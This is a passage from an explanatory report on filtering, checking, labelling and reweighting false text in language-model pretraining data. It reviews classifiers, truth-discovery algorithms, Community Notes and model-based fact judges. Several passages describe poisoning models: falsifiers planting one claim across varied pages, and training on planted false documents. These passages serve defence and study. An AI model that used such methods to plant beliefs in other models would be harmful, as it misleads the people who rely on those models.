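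To check the labels, they compared them with labels from two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the kappa scale, which corrects for chance agreement, the Qwen model scored 0.52 for technical correctness on a random sample, its lowest score across the 12 categories. The small model scored 0.72, which is odd because it was trained on Qwen's labels. The scoring method may explain this, since it allows each model two labels and counts any overlap as agreement. A model that often gives two neighbouring labels will overlap with others more easily, and kappa should correct for this only roughly.

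*Essential-Web v1.0* also recruited six people to label 1,150 documents by subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level, but not technical correctness. The six agreed with the AI models more than with one another, which the paper treats as a reason to use AI models as the reference. This is reasonable for deciding whether a page is a tutorial or a news article, but much less reassuring for correctness, because models that learned from similar web pages can share misconceptions, and no experts checked facts in the comparison.

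For one medical collection, the developers kept documents with the two highest correctness labels, then also applied DCLM's classifier. A model trained on the result scored 39.2% on medical exam questions, compared with 31.0% for one trained on DCLM's general corpus. But the developers had also selected documents by subject, type and reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correctness labels contributed, if anything.

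*DataMan* (2025) describes a model that rates documents from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including accuracy. Models trained on highly rated text were better at predicting other text and following instructions, so the ratings pick out useful documents. These results don't show whether pages rated 5 for accuracy contain fewer false statements than pages rated 2. To find out, people who know the subject would have to check a sample of both without seeing the ratings. The factual accuracy scores in the JoyAI-LLM Flash pipeline would need the same check.

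Some developers filter documents by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, but the work on DataMan found that perplexity is a poor guide to every one of its criteria. This is unsurprising for accuracy, because a language model can easily predict a widely repeated error.

### When false documents are rare

Suppose a developer built a classifier that correctly labels 90% of false documents and 90% of sound ones. The developer runs it on a million documents, 1% of which are seriously false.

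| | Seriously false | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 | 891,000 |

Only 8.3% of the 108,000 documents the classifier removes are false. Sound documents outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the sound documents removes more documents than correctly flagging most of the false ones. Ioannidis's argument about published findings uses the same arithmetic, except that true ideas are the rare kind. To reach 50% precision, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of sound documents.

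When harmful text is rare, much of what a filter flags can be harmless, even if its error rate is low. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used a safety classifier to score about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more, which they treated as harmful, held 5.5% of the tokens. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless text, about half of what it flagged would be harmless. A classifier for falsehood would probably make more mistakes, because falsehood is often harder than harm to detect from a page's wording.

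A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it reduces the share of false documents from 1% to about 0.11%, and a developer who already discards nine-tenths of the web may accept losing another tenth of the rest. The loss matters if the 99,000 sound documents it removes have something in common, such as an unusual subject or a clumsy style, because the corpus then loses most of its documents of that kind. Low precision also matters if a flag leads to anything more serious than deletion, such as a judgement that the whole site is unreliable.

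One way to raise precision is to run the classifier only where falsehood is common. If 20% of pages about miracle cures are false, the same classifier has a precision of 69% on them. Another way is to check the flagged documents a second time. If the second check is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the classifier's, precision rises to 45%, but 1,900 false documents remain instead of 1,000. Two AI models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so the second check works better if it compares the document's claims with outside evidence.

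The false documents a filter misses are harder to study than the documents it removes. A reviewer who read 1,000 random documents that the classifier kept would expect to find about one that was seriously false, so estimating the miss rate this way takes many thousands of careful readings. Planting known false documents in the input and counting how many get through takes less work, provided the planted documents resemble the false ones that really occur.

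### What fake-news detectors learn

Researchers have reported accuracy above 99% for programs that separate fake news from real news using only the text, and a curator could reasonably hope to use one as a filter. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined one of the most popular datasets behind these results. It contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged.

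The real and fake articles differ in much more than truth. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Each article also has a subject label, and no label appears in both groups, so a program given only the label gets a perfect score. In an ordinary test set, 19.4% of the articles also appear word for word in the training set.

When Verma removed all three giveaways, the F1 score of a simple classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words as well still left it at 0.926. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise Reuters, and the agency's general style was spread across too many words to remove.

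The decisive test used LIAR, a separate dataset of short statements with PolitiFact verdicts. Verma's three classifiers ranked false statements above true ones between 54% and 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. None was more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Part of the drop from their scores on the original data may be due to the switch from whole articles to single statements. A more capable model did not help. It scored higher than the simple classifiers on the original data but lost more accuracy when Verma tested it on new topics.

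Style is limited evidence of whether a document is true. If two reports of the same clinical trial are identical except that one says the drug halved deaths and the other says it doubled them, a detector that relies on style must give them nearly the same score, and it will be wrong about at least one. Writers of false text can also choose their style, and language models now let anyone produce competent news prose. The detector also penalises true text that is poorly written, such as a nurse's misspelled forum post about a real side effect.

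Style is still some evidence of reliability. Many fraudulent sites are carelessly written, and Reuters is more reliable than the outlets in the fake half of the dataset. But the publisher's name is more direct evidence, and anyone can inspect and challenge a list of publishers. To catch a well-written false report, a curator has to check its claims against something outside the document.

### What else the filters remove

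Developers knew early on that filters have drawbacks. The *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, from 2023, describes 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on text that differed in age, subject mix, and the strength of its quality and toxicity filters. The researchers found a trade-off between scores on standard tests and the risk of toxic output, and concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. They also could not predict a filter's effects from the kind of text it was applied to. When the training text and the test questions came from different periods, performance fell, and later fine-tuning did not make up for it. The models are very small by current standards, but the advice to test each filter by training on its output has held up, and Reflection's developers tested their filters this way.

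In the same work, removing toxic text also made models worse at recognising toxicity, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's summary in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2026). This fits the 4chan experiment, in which a model trained on some abusive text was easier to steer away from abuse.

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which people the filters remove from the text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each, found the names of people with entries in Wikidata (a public database linked to Wikipedia), and grouped them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They applied seven filters to the text that mentioned these people. The table gives the percentage removed for each group.

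| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list of offensive words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of hateful words | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText hate speech classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
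| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Most of the harm filters removed text about women at a noticeably higher rate than text about men. The pattern for origin is less clear. The Hatebase list removed more text about post-colonial people, the Shutterstock list removed less, and the classifiers showed little difference by origin among men. The two quality filters removed far more text about every group, and more about men than about women. The study didn't check whether the removed sentences were abusive. If women receive more abuse online, some of the difference reflects filters working as intended. The study covers only people prominent enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't show what happens to text by or about everyone else.

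Such losses affect accuracy as well as fairness, because the model has to guess any fact whose only page a filter removed.

Harm filters can also mistake a discussion of a falsehood for an endorsement of it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) therefore uses three categories instead of two: safe, toxic, and "topical" for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. An article about why some people believe the Earth is flat is topical, while a page that spreads health disinformation is toxic. The researchers estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1–4.1% of large web corpora and topical pages 3.4–10.6%. A filter that flags pages by subject, regardless of purpose, could therefore remove more pages that discuss harmful material, including refutations, than pages that promote it.

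Before deleting anything, a curator can have people read a sample of the flagged pages from each subject, with extra readings for subjects that have few pages in the corpus. If most of the flagged pages on a subject are refutations, first-hand reports or the only source for some fact, the curator should turn the filter off for that subject.

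## Comparing what sources say about the same fact

Suppose one page gives a village's founding date as 1312 and another as 1321. A curator can count how many other pages give each date and check how reliable those pages are on other facts, since the pages' style won't show which date is right. Truth discovery automates this process. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes it as combining conflicting information from many sources by estimating how reliable each source is.

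### Weighing votes by accuracy

We could identify the accurate sources if we knew the true values, and we could guess the true values if we knew the accurate sources. Truth discovery algorithms start with a guess and improve both estimates in turn. A typical one works as follows:

1. It extracts claims from each page and stores each one as a subject, an attribute and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).
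2. It groups the claims about the same attribute of the same subject.
3. It gives every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
4. Within each group, it treats each source's value as a vote, gives more weight to more accurate sources, and calculates how likely each value is to be true.
5. It resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values that the source gives.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the accuracies settle.

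TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin and colleagues published in 2007, was an early algorithm of this kind. In its basic form, it calculates the probability that a value is true as the probability that at least one of the sources giving it is right. Suppose one source that is 90% accurate says a bridge opened in 1931, and two that are each 60% accurate say 1932. The rule gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1932 a probability of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, although at most one of them can be right. TruthFinder reduces this overconfidence with a fixed correction.

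Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, also count the votes against a value. Let *A* be a source's accuracy and *n* the number of possible false values. The source gives the true value with probability *A* and any particular false value with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The weight of its vote is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

weight = ln[*nA*/(1 − *A*)]

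With *n* = 10, the source with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of ln 90 = 4.50. The other two have ln 15 = 2.71 each, so together they outweigh the first. To turn the weights into probabilities, we undo the logarithms, which gives 90 for 1931, 15 × 15 = 225 for 1932, and 1 for each of the nine dates that no source gave. The probability of 1932 is 225/(225 + 90 + 9), or about 0.69.

If one of the two less accurate sources copied the other, the copier's vote adds nothing. The probability of 1931 is then 90/(90 + 15 + 9), or about 0.79. Copying can seldom be established for certain, so the algorithm reduces a source's weight in proportion to the probability that it copied. If that probability is 50% and copiers typically copy 80% of their values, the source keeps 60% of its weight. The votes for 1932 then add up to 4.33, and 1931 is narrowly the more probable year, at 0.51.

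### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Two careful sources will often agree because there is only one right answer, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Shared mistakes are therefore much better evidence of copying than shared truths. For a test on bookshop data, Dong and colleagues assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each fact has 100 possible false values, and that copiers copy 80% of what they publish. Under those assumptions, each false value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each true value they share multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

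This calculation depends on which values are false, so the algorithm re-estimates both copying and accuracy in every round. In a small example from the same paper, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is entirely right, and two others have copied a bad source. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The algorithm gets all five right by the fourth round, and by the eleventh its estimate of the first source's accuracy has risen to 0.97.

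The bookshop data contained 24,364 listings from 877 online shops. The researchers compared each method's author lists with the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Correct author lists (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71 |
| Accuracy only | 79 |
| Copying only | 83 |
| TruthFinder | 83 |
| Accuracy and copying | 87 |
| Accuracy, copying and similar spellings | 89 |

With only 100 books, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the gain over a majority vote is large. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy, as a vote among the ten most-copied shops was right for 58% of the books.

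In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote. Copiers agree with one another, so they look accurate and get more weight. A curator who can't detect copying may therefore get better results by removing obvious duplicates and weighting the remaining sources equally.

### Truth discovery on two billion pages

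Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the idea at Google to 2.8 billion claims that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Their main problem was that the programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. In one example, four pages say that Obama's nationality is American, two say Kenyan and two say nothing, but misreadings by five programs produce 12 votes each for American and Kenyan. The researchers therefore estimated separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true, so that a site would not lose trust because a program had misread it.

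They scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites for trust, then checked ten claims from each of 100 randomly chosen sites with scores above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the claims were trivial, off the site's main topic or misread, and none failed because its claims were false. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

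This is good evidence that sites with high scores are reliable, including obscure ones. It is weaker evidence for deleting sites with low scores, because the researchers did no similar check on a random sample of those. A site may score low because it disagrees with a mistaken majority.

### Where the method breaks

The vote formula assumes that wrong sources scatter over many false values. When sources share an error, it gives them far too much weight. If three sources with an accuracy of 0.6 repeat the same misconception, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 gives the right answer, the misconception gets a probability of 3,375/(3,375 + 90 + 9), or 97%. The next round lowers the estimated accuracy of the source that was right. Dong and colleagues describe an adjustment for false values that occur unusually often, but it requires knowing how unevenly the errors are spread.

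An old report can also spread as news. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines, a false story that began in 2008 when a 2002 article resurfaced without its date.

Copy detection works well against exact copies but poorly against varied ones. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one unreliable source could not change any accepted value. But six falsifiers were enough when they copied half of their other values and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the source they copied was accurate about everything except the planted claim. These results predate language models, which can easily write thousands of differently worded pages that are accurate on ordinary facts but share one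 planted falsehood.

Many questions have several right answers. If one page names a woman's elder son and another names her younger son, an algorithm that allows only one true value per question will treat the answers as conflicting. *Knowledge-Based Trust* assumes a single true value, which earlier tests had suggested works well enough in practice. *SmartMTD* (2017) allows several true values and estimates two kinds of reliability for each source: how often the values it supports are true, and how often the values it rejects are false. Separating the two helps with sources that list only some of the right answers. Adding dates and places to claims removes other false conflicts, such as when pages give the voting age for different countries or years.

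The method also doesn't help with a claim that only one source makes. If no source gives a different value, a value from a source with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a probability of 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9, which is the source's accuracy. That accuracy is only the starting guess if the algorithm can't compare any of the source's other claims. Google's programs extracted only one claim from each of more than a billion pages. Grouping pages by website helps if the site is equally reliable throughout, but a village's founding date that appears in only one source is still unchecked.

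The method suits contested claims least, because reliable sources can't be expected to agree on an answer. An even split in the votes doesn't show that a claim is contested, since it could also come from misread pages, two right answers or a recent change. *Truth Discovery Algorithms (2014)*, an experimental comparison, found that the methods' assumptions and parameter settings made them hard to apply to the varied information on the web. Curators can use these methods most confidently on dates, names and quantities that many sources report independently.

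### Agreement among people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the system that X uses to add corrections to misleading posts, approaches the problem of shared bias differently. Users write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both rate well. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the core formula for predicting user *u*'s rating of note *n*:

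predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is a general baseline, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is after the model allows for viewpoint. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a single line of opinion, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. X estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking users for their politics, by minimising prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. If one side rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the model can fit the ratings with a large *f*ₙ. If both sides rate it highly, only a high *i*ₙ fits.

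To appear publicly, a note needs *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks. The penalty on *i*ₙ also means that a note needs many ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, a note with *k* ratings has

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k*/(*k* + 8.97),

where *r* is the average part of its ratings that the baseline, the users' generosity and their viewpoints don't explain. A note with *r* = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with *r* = 0.5 needs 36. Only about 9% of notes are ever published, on average 26 hours after the post.

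The ratings measure helpfulness, which may not track truth. On some subjects, the published notes are very accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. It adds that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers, so they are not a fully independent source. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how the system works across languages, cites a report that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never won enough agreement to be published. Publication is therefore fairly good evidence that a note is right, but there is hardly any reason to think a note is wrong just because it was not published.

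Part of the problem may be that a single line of opinion, from left to right, is too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided users politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. Still, a correct note that cites a health agency could go unpublished because people who distrust the agency reject it.

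Rewarding agreement can also weaken it as evidence, because people may rate what they expect others to say. In September 2022, the platform began basing users' permission to write notes partly on whether their ratings matched the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought the platform that October, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. However, established users shifted more than new ones, as we would expect if the rule had changed their behaviour.

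A curator could give extra weight to a claim that outlets with opposing slants both report. Such outlets are less likely to share a bias, though they may still have copied the same press agency. Requiring this agreement before keeping a claim would be a mistake, because it would exclude well-established findings that one political camp rejects.

### Language models as judges of facts

A curator can also check each claim against a trusted reference, such as a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as subjects, attributes and values. A language model can turn a sentence into the same form, find the matching entry and compare the two. Alber and colleagues, who ran the medical poisoning experiment, also used a knowledge graph to screen their models' output.

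Coverage is the main limitation. The Google researchers checked claims against Freebase, a large knowledge graph of the time, and treated a claim as false if Freebase gave only other values for the same attribute. Even with this generous rule, they could label only 26% of the claims true or false. The rule also marks a true claim as false when Freebase lists other correct values but omits the claimed one.

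Where no reference text exists, a curator might use a language model's internal state to estimate whether a claim is true. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with checking claims against a reference. They studied finetuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of texts. Three models with about 7 billion parameters wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, which the researchers split into single claims. One filter kept the claims that a Wikipedia text supported. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a claim is true. The researchers then finetuned the models on the claims that each filter kept and tested them on new subjects.

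For biographies by one of the models, Mistral-7B, the percentages of correct claims were:

| Training text | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| No finetuning | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Model's own text, randomly filtered | 53.4% |
| Model's own text, filtered by Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| Model's own text, filtered by internal beliefs | 76.6% |

The internal filter outperformed the Wikipedia filter even though it selected less accurate text. Newman and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts, even true ones, encourages a model to make claims about things it hasn't learned. The finetuned model improved but gave only about 10 claims per biography, down from 63, and declined to answer 29% of the time.

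Applying the same filter to a pretraining corpus would be risky. Finetuning can teach a model to stay within what it has already learned, but pretraining is meant to teach it new facts. A filter based on what an earlier model had learned would tend to remove the unfamiliar truths most useful for training the new model, and keep misconceptions that the earlier model had absorbed.

The experiment was also partly circular. The researchers trained the probes on verdicts from a program that compared claims with Wikipedia, then used the same program to grade the finetuned models. The probes' training data covered different people and topics from the final test, so the probes could not have memorised its answers, but they may have learned the program's systematic errors as well as the truth. A similar problem could affect any corpus that a language model has judged, because a later curator may use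 a model trained on that corpus as the next judge. Comparing the two models' verdicts would not reveal the errors they share.

Outside evidence can break this circularity. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, starting the loop with source accuracies based on Freebase instead of a uniform 0.8 cut the average squared error in one version of the model from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, so the true gain may be smaller. For a language model judge, the equivalent is a set of claims that people have checked against documents or measurements, including popular misconceptions and true statements that sound wrong.

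### The cost of checking every claim

In the finetuning experiment, each biography written by the untuned models contained between 47 and 78 claims in at most 1,000 tokens. Ordinary web text is probably less dense. If it has one checkable claim per 25 tokens, a trillion tokens contain 40 billion claims. Human checkers spending five minutes on each claim would need about 1.7 million working years.

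Suppose instead that a small language model reads 1,000 tokens of evidence for each claim and writes a 50-token verdict, at assumed prices of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Reading the evidence would cost $4 million and writing the verdicts $0.8 million. Extracting the claims, at 20 tokens each, would add about $0.4 million. The total is roughly $5 million per trillion tokens, or about $30 million for a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. A judge that cost 20 times as much per token would raise the total to about $100 million per trillion. These figures leave out the cost of searching for the evidence and would change in proportion to the assumed prices and density of claims.

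A well-funded developer could therefore afford a cheap check of every claim, but even a judge that was right 99% of the time would give 400 million wrong verdicts per trillion tokens. Many of the checks would also be redundant, because the same claims appear on many pages. It would be more efficient to group identical claims, check each group once, and reserve the expensive judge for claims on which independent sources conflict and for subjects that few pages cover.

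## Removing, labelling, reweighting or rewriting false text

When a check shows that a page is probably wrong, the curator must decide whether to remove it, label it with its source, change how often it appears in training, or rewrite it.

### Removing text

Removing the smallest piece of text that contains the problem is usually best. If a good history of China repeats the myth that people can see the Great Wall from the Moon, the curator can delete that sentence and keep the rest. If a site invents its news, the curator can drop the whole site, because editing it sentence by sentence isn't worth the effort. In both cases, the curator should store the deleted text with the reason for deleting it, in case later evidence shows that the text was true.

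In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) compared removal with two alternatives. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on DCLM text and tested them on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, untouched | 55.7 | 35.2 |
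| The best-scoring 70% of a larger pool | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| 240 billion tokens, untouched | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| 160 billion tokens, labelled by website | 56.7 | 38.5 |

Removing the lowest-scoring documents raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points, but so did training on more text without removing anything. Gao and colleagues trained each model once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so differences of this size could be due to chance. They also scored the documents with DCLM's quality classifier, which had already filtered this corpus and doesn't measure truth. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing only false claims.

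The main drawback of removal is lost coverage, including knowledge of what people wrongly believe. A model trained without any mention of the Great Wall myth would have to judge it from general knowledge when a user repeated it, and couldn't explain where the myth came from or why people find it convincing. Deleting every page that contains the myth makes this worse because it also removes most refutations, which almost always have to state the myth. As with the widespread scams mentioned earlier, it is safer to delete most of the bare repetitions and keep the refutations, along with a few of the original pages.

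The curator can check for excessive removal by asking the trained model whether the myth is true, who believes it and what is wrong with their reasons. If the model correctly denies the myth but can't answer the other questions, the curator has probably removed the pages that discuss it.

### Labelling text with its source

Metadata conditioning keeps the text and adds information about it before the text begins. MeCo, a method from Gao and colleagues, puts the website's address at the start of each page. The model receives the address as input, but training scores only its predictions of the page's text, so it learns to use addresses without learning to write them.

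For the last 10% of training, known as the cooldown, the model sees pages without addresses, which prepares it for ordinary use, when nobody supplies an address. On tests without addresses, a model that saw them throughout training averaged 50.3, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. With the cooldown, the average was 56.7, which ordinary training reached only with 50% more text. The method also raised the average for models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

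Labelling by website takes almost no extra computing time, because crawlers already record the addresses. Labels that a model must write take much more. Gao and colleagues also tried short topic labels, and producing them took about as much computing time as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

Labelling training text to control a model's output dates back to at least 2019, when the language model CTRL was trained on documents that began with codes for their source, so that users could choose a style. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues labelled pretraining text with scores from a model of human preferences. Users could then ask for high-scoring text and get output that people preferred.

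When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a meaningless code, MeCo's average was still 56.7. The model could have worked out from the text which codes marked good sites, and learned to trust Wikipedia more than a gossip site. Or it could just have benefited from knowing which pages belonged together. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Later work found smaller and less consistent benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Their version of MeCo did no better than ordinary training, perhaps because they used different data, models and testing software. Putting full page addresses in front of 90% of the text helped. After 60 billion tokens, the model matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked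 examples. Without examples, the final scores were nearly equal (46.9 and 46.7). Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more detailed labels. The scores below are averages over nine tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Label in front of the page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
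| Full address | 47.7 |
| Educational quality, as a whole number | 46.6 |
| Educational quality, in tenths | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |

Of the labels placed before the text, only the detailed ones helped. The model again needed 60 billion tokens to match the 100-billion-token baseline when given either the full address or the quality score in tenths. Using both together gave no further benefit by the end of training. These results suggest that a simple "reliable" or "doubtful" label may be too coarse to help in that position. The whole-number quality score did help a little when it came after the page and the model had to predict it, raising the average to 47.1.

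These experiments mostly measured how fast models learned and how they scored on general tests. The quality scores measured how educational a page was, not how accurate it was.

### Whether labels teach a model what to trust

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li mixed invented biographies with unrelated junk text and found that putting a special token in front of the biographies helped a model remember them. They argued that a website's name could likewise help a model recognise good sources. The junk did not contradict the biographies, so the experiment did not test whether a label can help a model choose between conflicting claims.

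Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that gave famous people new names, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random codes. One code marked statements that always fitted the other training text, which might say that xyz was a queen, and the other marked statements that never did.

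The researchers then gave the model new statements, some with each code, and no other text about the new names. Its answers to questions about these people showed that it had learned more from the statements with the reliable code. The difference was small but appeared consistently across 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to trust a label. In another version, where the codes were right about which statements to trust 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable code more than true statements with the unreliable one. Labelling a respected source could therefore make its mistakes more damaging. On one test, the model also did better with statements carrying a code it had never seen than with those carrying the reliable code, and this result is unexplained.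 The experiments used artificial data. The researchers also warn that anyone who learned to imitate signs of reliability could use them to poison a model.

A model may favour sources that agree with the majority. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on conflicting facts about fictional people, attributed to two groups of invented newspapers. When other training text mostly supported one group, the model came to favour that group on new facts too, but it had almost no preference when the support was equal. Labels therefore offer little protection against a misconception that most of the corpus repeats.

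A written warning may not stop a model from believing false text, even when the model understands the warning. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes further training models on false documents that began with a notice that someone had planted them to make models believe something false. When asked, the models readily identified the documents as untrustworthy. Training still increased their belief in the claims, and the notices weakened that belief only for egregious falsehoods.

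This is probably because training still rewards the model for predicting the false text after the notice. In the earlier experiment, the model could learn how reliable the codes were because it had seen many statements that other text supported or contradicted. Warnings on only a few suspicious pages would be a much weaker signal, so a curator who uses labels should probably apply them consistently across the corpus and include many pages whose claims other pages can confirm or refute.

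Models can also come to rely too heavily on a label. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models on multiple-choice questions in which a high score always marked the correct answer. When they moved the high score to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 97–100% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the score made almost no difference. Without scores, the models still got 72–78% right, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. These labels marked individual answers during fine-tuning, which probably encourages more dependence than including website names in pretraining.

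Models also make limited use of labels in their prompts. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested whether models would accept corrupted search results marked as high or low in reliability. Gemma-4-31B accepted 68.4% of those marked "High" and 63.6% of those marked "Low". *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models respond more to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

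A label for a whole source also can't show that the source is more credible on some claims than on others, which *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) calls claim-dependent credibility. A supplement maker's website may state a vitamin's chemical formula correctly and exaggerate its benefits on the same page. For important subjects, the curator can give a page separate labels for its date, author and funder.

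To test the labels, the curator can ask the model about the same claim with a reliable source, an unreliable source and no source. If the answers never change, the model has learned nothing from the labels. If the answers always follow the label, even for well-established facts such as the capital of France, the model relies on the labels too much.

### Showing the model some text more often

If a model copies the frequencies in its corpus, a curator can make it favour an accurate claim by repeating the pages that state it. Suppose 30 accurate pages describe the side effects of a rare drug and 70 pages repeat the same false claim about them. The accurate version gets a probability of 30%. If the model sees each accurate page *w* times, this becomes

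30*w* / (30*w* + 70).

If 30 pages are true and 70 are false, giving the true pages five times the weight (*w* = 5) makes their share 150/220, or 68%. Showing the model only a random fifth of the false pages gives the same share, because 30/(30 + 14) is also 68%. This takes less computation, but the model loses anything true that appears only on the omitted pages.

The calculation assumes that repeated copies are as useful as new pages, which is optimistic because a model can memorise a page's wording and still fail to use its facts. Repetition also reinforces the trusted source's mistakes, choice of subjects and style. The curator can look for these problems by asking the model about the repeated facts in new words and checking whether the source's known errors have become more common in the model's answers.

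*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer credible sources when statements in a prompt conflict, but that repeating a statement can reverse this preference. Although the experiment didn't involve training, its result is a reason to remove copies of a false claim before adding copies of the true one.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, address a different imbalance. In their example, a corpus says that Brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it says that Brand B's are blue. A model may then learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand. Both statements in the corpus are true, and the falsehood comes from the model's own guess about Brand B. Their method finds such guesses and makes them less likely:

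1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and record the answers it finds most probable.
2. For each type of question, collect the 20 answers it gives most often.
3. Pair the right answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn at random from that collection.
4. Train the model to prefer the right answer in each pair.

The last step minimises the following loss:

−log σ(β[log(*p*ₜ/*p*ₜ⁰) − log(*p*𝒻/*p*𝒻⁰)]) + λ × (ordinary prediction penalty)

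Here *p*ₜ and *p*𝒻 are the current probabilities of the true and false answers, and *p*ₜ⁰ and *p*𝒻⁰ are their values before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β and λ set the strength of each part. The part before the plus sign is direct preference optimisation, which rewards widening the gap between the two answers. But if the true answer starts out very unlikely, the model can widen the gap just by making the false answer less likely. The ordinary penalty is meant to make the true answer more likely.

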